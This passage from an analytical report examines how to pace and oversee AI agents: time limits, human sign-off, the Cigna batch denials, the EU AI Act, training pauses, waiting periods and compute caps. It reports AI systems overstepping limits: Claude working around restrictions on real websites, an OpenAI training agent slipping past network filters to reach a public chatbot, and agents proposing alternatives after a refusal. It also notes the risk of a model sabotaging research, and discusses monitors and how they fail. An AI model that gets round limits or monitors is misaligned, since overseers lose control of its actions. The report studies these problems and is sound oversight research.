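| 10 minutes | 67% | 14% | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 86% | 33% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 96% | 67% | 11% |
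| 8 hours | 99% | 89% | 33% |

An agent with a 30-minute limit stops for seven checks during a four-hour job. If each check takes an hour, the job takes 11 hours instead of four.

The share of time an agent spends working depends only on the ratio of the wait, W, to the time limit, T. Halving the wait therefore raises this share as much as doubling the limit. With a 30-minute limit and an hour's wait, either change raises it from 33% to 50%. But doubling the limit also lets the agent change twice as much between checks, so a company that wants more work from its agents should first try to answer them faster.

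Checking agents' work becomes difficult when one person supervises many of them. If each check takes 10 minutes and lets an agent work for another 30, one person can keep only three agents working at a time, however many are waiting. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes review as the next bottleneck now that AI has sped up coding.

A faster agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for checks. Suppose a company limits the number of steps between checks instead of the time, and a new model completes in five minutes the steps that used to take 30. If the agent then waits an hour for each check, it is active only 8% of the time. The limit still works, because the agent changes no more between checks than before, but the company gets little benefit from the extra speed.

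Some checks save more effort than they take. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the research tasks staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. In the other 54%, a person who checks a quarter of the way through may be able to prevent most of the wasted effort.

Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). It also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and it credited its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

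The 88% figure does not prove that people held progress back, since steering a change might take a minute or a day. But any step that needs a person limits how much faster agents can help. If a change takes an agent 180 minutes and a person 60, an agent ten times as fast cuts the total from 240 minutes to 78. Even an infinitely fast agent can't get it below 60. Human involvement therefore slows development even if nobody decides to slow it, and companies have a growing incentive to remove that involvement.

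Google DeepMind soon gave a different account of its speed. In an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true if AI's help had mostly kept progress on its existing trend, or if that help became much more valuable in the weeks after the October report.

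### When an agent reaches its limit

A limit works only if the agent stops there. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

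Anthropic had already tightened its limits in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can stop even an action that takes only a second, as long as it detects the problem.

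Suspending internet access depends less on people recognizing harmful actions, because it limits where an agent can act and so also prevents harmful actions that nobody thought to look for. A shorter time limit would have helped much less, because an agent can submit a form on a website almost as soon as it starts. But suspending access also makes testing less realistic. An evaluation on simulated websites may not reveal what a model would do on real ones, and people may then discover it only after release.

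Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would change how an agent responds to a limit. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The code also ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). This is almost the opposite of level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where an agent keeps trying until it gets past an obstacle.

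An agent that must stop at a restriction instead of working around it leaves some tasks unfinished. If it attempts 200 tasks overnight and meets a restriction in 5% of them, ten are unfinished in the morning. A person who needs 15 minutes to sort out each one spends two and a half hours on them. Much of this effort prevents no harm, because many of the workarounds would have been harmless.

Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much harm the workarounds would otherwise cause. Suppose finishing a task is worth $100 and one workaround in 1,000 causes serious harm. The rule is then worthwhile if that harm averages more than $100,000, which a permanent loss of important data could easily exceed. A company may still prefer the workarounds if it gets the $100 and somebody else suffers the harm.

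Failed tasks can also reveal faulty rules. Rules can be as incomplete as objectives, and one that blocks useful, harmless work probably needs revising. If the agent stops and reports which rule stopped it, people can change the rule, but if it finds a workaround, they might not realize anything was wrong. Microsoft intends a revised version of the code to guide its models from 2027. The company had not used the draft in training, so nobody yet knows how many tasks its models would leave unfinished.

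## Whether human sign-off is a real decision

When an agent stops at a limit, someone has to decide whether it may continue. Human sign-off protects people only if the approver understands the request, has time to consider it and is free to refuse.

### How a sign-off rule works

A sign-off rule has to specify which actions need approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether people can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a more concrete list that an automatic checker uses to decide what to block, including permanently destroying data, sending it outside the company, turning off logging, searching for usable passwords, and changing shared systems.

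The rule also has to specify who approves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that approvers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for refusing. An employee whose boss complains about every delay may be reluctant to refuse, even with the authority to do so.

Approvers need to see what an action will do, but many prompts show them only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. Approvers may also need to know what the agent did earlier, because steps that look safe individually can together cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes approval screens that link an agent's past actions to their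 combined consequences.

People who sign off on an AI's actions also need time to decide. In 2018 a self-driving car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine. The operator was legally in charge but had no chance to make a decision. A sign-off rule can avoid this problem by treating silence as a refusal, so that the agent waits if nobody answers.

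Finally, the rule has to cover what the agent does after a refusal. When Anthropic's automatic checker blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. When a person refuses, the boundary can be less clear. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the boundary.

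### Refusing an action does not revise the objective

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill, and the agent asks to delete old backups. A manager refuses because the company would need them after a failure. The agent's objective is still only to reduce the bill, so it may next propose deleting the logs or moving the backups to cheaper, less reliable storage. The manager could refuse twenty such proposals, and the objective would still not include recovery from a failure.

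The reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model let people replace the objective, but refusing a single action leaves it unchanged unless someone adds the reason for the refusal to the agent's instructions or training. Here the manager would add that the company must always be able to restore its data, and the agent would then apply this rule to proposals the manager never sees.

If an approver refuses a harmful proposal without giving feedback, the agent can also keep proposing other harmful ways to reach the same goal until one is approved. If the approver misses one harmful proposal in ten and the agent makes ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

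Anthropic reuses some refusals to test the automatic checker that screens Claude's actions. It assembled 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Testing on these cases improves the checker, but Claude's own objective changes only if Anthropic also uses such cases to retrain Claude or rewrite its instructions.

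### What sign-off costs in speed

Suppose people must do a share h of the work, measured by the time it originally took, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much extra processors speed up a program. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to human effort in work with AI. If a job used to take people 100 hours and they must still do 5 of them, an AI that is 100 times as fast does the rest in 0.95 hours. The job then takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 20 times as fast.

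| Share people must do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

With a slow AI, cutting the human share of the work, h, from 5% to 1% speeds up the job by only about a third. With an AI 100 times as fast as people, the same cut makes the job three times as fast. Once the AI is more than 1/h times as fast as people (20 times when h is 5%), a company in a hurry gains more by halving the human share than by buying a model twice as fast.

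The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies it to chip design, points out that real work overlaps, so an agent can start one task while a person checks another. Overlapping the work reduces waiting but does not give the reviewer more hours. If each job needs five hours of a person's time, that person can finish eight jobs in a 40-hour week, however fast the agents are.

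A company can reduce h by asking for fewer approvals or by having people spend less time on each. The second is easier to hide, because a person still signs every action and the written rule doesn't change.

### Approvals by the thousand

A reviewer who has to approve 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day has 2.9 seconds for each. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent less, according to company records that ProPublica published with The Capitol Forum in 2023. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a computer compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average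 of 1.2 seconds each.

One doctor denied about 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, they would have needed 50,000 hours, the work of roughly 150 full-time doctors over the same two months. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared, which rewarded speed.

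Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. But former Cigna doctors confirmed the quick rejections, and a former executive who helped build the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

People made the real decisions when they chose what to put on the list. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. It estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it added the test. Reviewing that one decision carefully could have done more for patients than signing each denial. Mistakes in the list were also unlikely to be discovered, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

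### Whether people notice a bad request

Approval rates are high for coding agents too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others will approve 99.9% of requests.

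Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and real users may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the testers had little at stake throughout.

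*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, found that when an agent asked people to approve each action, they approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond its task, or about 40%. That is a poor result, but Anthropic's testers did much worse. The two studies used different tasks and requests, so the reason for the difference isn't clear.

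Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents, and in 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may be due to fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

Experts also struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They rejected nearly half the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but their rejections did not protect anyone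 from the bias. In a summary of the research, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Judges, by contrast, do not seem to defer too much to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date, and finds at most very modest effects on judges' decisions. The first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, found no effect. But ignoring advice can also do harm. A policy brief by the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) cites a study which found that judges would have jailed considerably fewer people, without making the public less safe, if they had followed the algorithm.

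Anthropic responded to its own results by taking people out of most approvals. In August 2026 it began making auto mode, in which the automatic checker reviews actions so the user doesn't have to, the default for many Claude Code customers. Among business customers that adopted it, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. This is an example of the pressure on h, although here the checker may well be safer than human review. The checker mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. It is less likely to detect that the user's instruction left something out, so people still need to revise the objective.

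### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European Union law requires companies to design AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to hire people or assess borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

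Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Its closest rule to sign-off covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. The article sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could meet the article's wording with a warning about automation bias and an override button that almost nobody uses, although a regulator might reasonably object that such oversight is not effective.

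These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and lending. They begin on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

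The law's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and keeping the original date would have risked significantly higher costs. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, also presents the changes as a step toward a more competitive Europe. Late standards are a good reason to delay enforcement, since companies can't easily comply without them. But the EU postponed only the safeguards, and companies may keep selling the systems in the meantime.

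If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage companies from correcting a system's objectives, because if adding a missing goal counts as a significant change, a company that adds one has to meet all the requirements.

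### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when officials follow them. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, fourteen emphasize that people must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. (Proposals for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons have the same problem.)

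Green's first criticism is that most research finds people can't do what these rules ask. They follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining how an algorithm works sometimes made people trust its mistakes more, though ZEW cites an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people recognize a biased algorithm.

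Green concludes from this that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. If an agency proposed to let an unreliable algorithm decide who goes to prison, people would ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. If the agency added that a judge would make the final decision, the proposal would sound much safer, even if the judge couldn't reliably spot the algorithm's errors. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing on the condition that it did not determine the sentence. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in that case it needs to be reliable.

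Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who use it. When police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false face-recognition match, the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators had made a serious mistake, but their superiors had chosen the system and given it to them.

Green's remedy is close to revising a system's objectives. If an algorithm ignores something that matters to a decision, the agency should change the algorithm, or stop using it if it can't, rather than rely on staff to make up for the omission case by case. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to publish evidence that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. Green was writing about government systems that mostly predict or recommend, before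 companies used AI agents widely, but Anthropic's experiment found much the same weakness in people who approve agents' actions.

### How to make sign-off a real decision

The poor results come largely from people who approve many similar requests with little time or information, so one reply to Green is to ask reviewers for fewer and more important decisions. Anthropic estimates that about 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. If the reviewer with 10,000 actions a day had to approve only those, they would have about 80 approvals a day and about six minutes for each.

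People seem more willing to refuse larger requests. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Many of the plan rejections are probably about taste, not danger, but they are still useful because the user usually has to say what they want instead, which changes the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who divides decisions similarly. He lets the checker handle all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he looks at each review himself.

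Requiring fewer approvals is risky if someone keeps the wrong ones. In the experiment on user-written policies, some participants wrote their own rules for what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants analyzed, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (plausible range 10 to 40) than asking for approval of every action did. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that ordinary users should not have to decide alone which actions are consequential.

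Companies can also make more actions reversible by default. An agent's deletions could go to a folder that keeps files for 30 days, and its emails could be held for an hour before they are sent. Nobody would then need to approve each one in advance, as long as someone checks them before the time runs out. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether people could recover from the action, which would help users focus on the requests where they couldn't. Some actions, such as publishing a password, will still need approval beforehand.

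More time helps only if approvers use it to think. Green mentions one promising technique, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. A company could also limit how many approvals one person handles in a day, which would stop it from quietly reducing h by rushing its reviewers. But raising the time per approval from 3 seconds to 6 minutes takes 120 times as many hours unless the number of approvals falls.

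To know whether any of this works, companies have to measure how well approvers tell harmful requests from good ones. They can plant requests that they know to be harmful, as Anthropic did, and count how many the approvers catch and how many good requests the approvers refuse. The overall refusal rate is not enough, since someone who tossed a coin would refuse half of all requests. If approvers catch 300 planted requests in a row, the formula used for rare faults gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of requests like those.

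These measures do more to answer Green's doubts about whether people can oversee AI than to answer the worry that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. Excellent approvers might make it easier to defend a system that nobody should use. Recording why approvers refuse requests would help with this second problem. If they refuse 5% of an agent's requests for the same reason every month, they are catching a fault that nobody has fixed, and the company should revise the objective or withdraw the agent.

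## How much time pauses, waiting periods and compute caps buy

Rollouts, autonomy limits and sign-off apply to a model a company has already built. If the next model works several times as fast, the company may need new limits and more reviewers, and pacing deployment gives it time to prepare them.

A company can slow AI deployment by training a more capable model later or with less computing power, or by finishing the model on schedule and holding back its use. Delaying release is the most visible way to hold back use, but a new model may have a larger effect inside the company, where it writes code, runs experiments and prepares training data for its successor. This internal use is also deployment. If the model's objective is flawed, it can pass the flaw on to its successor before anyone outside the company has tried the model. Lifland and colleagues add that a capable enough model could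 sabotage the research or align the next model to itself.

### The main estimates

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time several measures would buy, using its own computer model of AI progress. In Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the delay is to the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress once AI does most AI research. Lifland uses more specific milestones for waiting periods:

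| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| New models wait 14 days before helping to build others | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| New models wait 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
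| The same 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Capabilities research gets at most 15% of computing power | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Those for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Lifland's figures are medians, and those for the longer wait come from wide ranges of outcomes. Larsen and Dean's estimate, which they call rough, also assumes a January 2027 start. Nobody has tried any of these measures long enough to test the predictions, so the ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of weeks.

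### Short pauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* can trigger a pause. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, its top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it did not need any outsider's approval to restart.

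OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, announced that month, was only partial, since work on customer products and smaller training runs continued. OpenAI used the slowdown to isolate its test environments from the internet and extend its monitoring. It also improved its reward models, which score a model's behavior during training, so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe behavior. Changing a reward model directly revises a model's objectives, because the model learns to pursue what the reward model scores highly.

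The pause was fairly expensive. It delayed research and used extra computing power for monitoring, and outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did catch this one.

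OpenAI did not restart the run. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the company planned a new run with more alignment work and that the reward system already penalized such escapes. So OpenAI could not fix the problem just by adding a rule against them to the objective. The pause lasted until October 1. ChatGPT and other customer products kept running during it, which limited the commercial cost.

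This appears to be the incident in which OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the run after a person began investigating. In August, OpenAI had told its teams to pause a run if they could not clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, they should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. By November, OpenAI had a system that could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. Jobs also stop automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

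These pauses gave OpenAI time to repair known faults, but they probably delayed more capable models by less time than they lasted, because much of the research continued. OpenAI ended them when it judged its safeguards good enough. This is better than restarting on a fixed date with the repairs unfinished, but it leaves the decision to the company that is losing money while it waits. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

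### Why a six-week training delay buys so little

In November Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

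Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The main reason is that research continues during the six weeks. People and existing models keep finding better training methods, and they can use the chips meant for the run for experiments. The delayed run therefore produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier, and the next model might not be delayed at all.

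The company loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If the new model would speed up research by 6% compared with the old one, going without it for 42 days slows progress by about 2.5 days. If it would speed up research by 50%, the same delay slows progress by three weeks. The estimate depends on how much one new model adds, and a six-week delay should gain more time as AI takes over more of the research.

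Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from a new product even if the world gains only a few days before AI becomes dangerous.

Anthropic also gets the full six weeks to work on this model. It can improve the training data and plan how to teach the model its objective, which is much easier before pretraining than after. Protecting the weights matters for later corrections too, because a company cannot revise the objective of a stolen copy.

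Outsiders would struggle to check such a delay, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have started. It could announce a delay when its chips were late anyway. Embedded evaluators could compare the start date with internal schedules, but the company could easily change those schedules.

### Waiting periods

During a waiting period, a company may build and sell a new model but may not use it to improve later ones. Amodei's proposed law, which Lifland quotes, would impose this wait on models significantly more capable than earlier ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding, while still allowing routine uses such as writing code to filter data.

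Anthropic has begun a smaller version as an experiment. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on more capable ones.

The effect of a wait can grow from one model to the next. Suppose people need 120 days to build a model without AI help, and the first model doubles the speed of research, the second quadruples it, and the third makes it eight times as fast. During a wait, researchers can use only the older models.

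| Model | Days to build, no wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| Third | 30 | 37 | 60 |
| Fourth | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 225 | 246 | 300 |

With a 60-day wait, the second model arrives 30 days late, the third 60 and the fourth 75. Because the delay grows with each model, Lifland expects the automation of white-collar work to be delayed longer than the earlier milestones. The wait has little effect if AI hardly speeds up research, so Lifland and colleagues think people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule.

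Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some practice. Ideally, the rule would exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could use each exemption to mislabel work that improves capabilities. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is another weakness, because a company that improves its models a little every week could argue that no single version is significantly better than the last. The delay would then be shorter than estimated.

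A wait gives people time to find flaws in a model's objective before the model helps shape its successor. Two weeks is enough to find some of them. In the earlier example of a staged rollout, 1,000 staff needed about 15 days to find a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses. A wait of 60 to 90 days gives time to outside testers and to customers, who will use the model in ways staff did not think of. But it is too short to reveal a harm that takes six months to develop, such as dependence on a chatbot.

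A company can earn money from a new model while it waits to use the model for research, so a waiting period is easier to afford than a delayed release. The main drawback for the company is slower research. The public may also see new capabilities before the company uses them to build something stronger. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait of perhaps nine months, during which researchers would have to work with considerably older models.

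### Minimum gaps between releases

A minimum gap between releases delays public use of new models but not internal use. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that companies agree to wait two weeks longer before their next frontier release, then lengthen the gap by about two weeks after each release, up to a limit such as 12 or 24 weeks. Companies would use the time for outside testing and for publishing summaries of each model's risks.

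If each gap between releases had to be two weeks longer than the last, a company that now releases a model every five weeks would have to wait 7, 9, 11 and then 13 weeks. It would release four models in 40 weeks instead of eight. Anyone can check release dates, which makes this rule much easier to enforce than one about research inside the company. People would still have to agree on which models count as frontier releases and which are minor updates.

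A minimum gap between public releases gives testers more time to find faults before millions of people encounter them. But if the company continues training and uses each new model internally, more capable models may arrive just as soon. The public would then see them later and in larger jumps, which is what supporters of iterative deployment fear. The company would also give up revenue from finished models while it waits. A minimum gap looks clearly worse than a waiting period for slowing the development of dangerous AI, though it could be useful alongside one.

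### Compute caps

A compute cap limits how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean would first have each company record what its chips are doing, sort the work into categories, and publish each category's share of the computing power after an independent auditor had checked the figures. In their example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers, and 4% to other research, including safety. Most of the rest runs safety filters or sits idle.

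The cap would then move computing power out of the first category. A company that went from 64% to 15% would have less than a quarter as much computing power for capabilities research. But the cap is a share of a growing total. If the company's computing power tripled every year, 15% of it would equal 45% of the original total after one year and would pass the original 64% after about 16 months. This calculation ignores better algorithms and help from AI, but it shows why a large cut might delay capabilities research by about a year rather than a decade.

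A cap fixed at an absolute amount would not loosen in this way. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting computing for AI research to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, or to zero, until a longer-term policy is ready.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments, data preparation, training, and the use of AI agents in any of these. They admit they cannot define the category precisely. A model that finds bugs in its own reasoning, for example, could be both safer and more capable.

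Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by requiring companies to publish their safety research. In their example, a company reserves 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety work, which leaves 5% for capabilities. A company that hid capabilities research in the safety share would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its rivals. Publishing too much could reveal valuable algorithms or push companies toward less relevant experiments, so Lifland and colleagues would start with about 5% for published research and raise the share as the rules improved.

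A company could also evade the rule through its customers. It might pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and count the computing as customer service. Lifland and colleagues would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do. Even a rule that reserved all computing for customers would not stop all progress, because companies could prepare data beforehand and people could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

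Technical checks may not catch such evasion. One proposed check is to restrict communication between servers, because they normally exchange far more data when training a model than when answering customers. But reinforcement learning consists largely of a model attempting tasks and receiving scores, which needs little communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that current prototypes of these checks would probably be ineffective. Auditors with access to the company's records seem more promising.

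A company can soften the effect of a cap by selling the computing power it no longer uses for capabilities research. When Larsen and Dean cut the capabilities share in their example to about 20%, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would keep its present revenue but lose future models. Other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, so people would have more time and more computing power for finding flaws in objectives. Larsen and Dean still think a year would probably be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to prepare a stronger policy.

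Governments could combine a cap with the tax on research computing. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* adds a separate limit on any single training run, in case companies evade the other two. The cap would address sudden dangers such as misalignment, while the tax would address harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt.

### How other models compare

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simpler model. It measures progress by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the longest tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. Since computing power and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve the growth rate of time horizons.

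Suppose time horizons double every six months and a dangerous capability is four doublings away. It would arrive in two years at that rate and in four years at half that rate, a delay of two years. If it were eight doublings away, the delay would be four years. A permanently lower growth rate therefore delays a danger longer the farther away it is. A single cut followed by growth at the old rate, as with a fixed percentage cap, causes roughly the same delay however far away the danger is.

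The simpler model assumes that AI systems cannot improve AI software very rapidly without more computing power. If they can, slowing the growth of computing power will buy less time than the model implies. The AI Futures Project's model includes AI systems that do research, but they still depend heavily on computing power for experiments. The degree of dependence is a matter of judgment, and the project estimated it by polling human researchers.

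A separate analysis with a modified version of the project's model considers a much larger cut. If a company had a tenth of the computing power for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, progress would be about six times slower (80% range 3.5 to 8). Progress would slow tenfold at first, but researchers would still find better algorithms, which would make each chip more productive and recover part of the lost speed. If new algorithms were very hard to find, the slowdown would be closer to tenfold.

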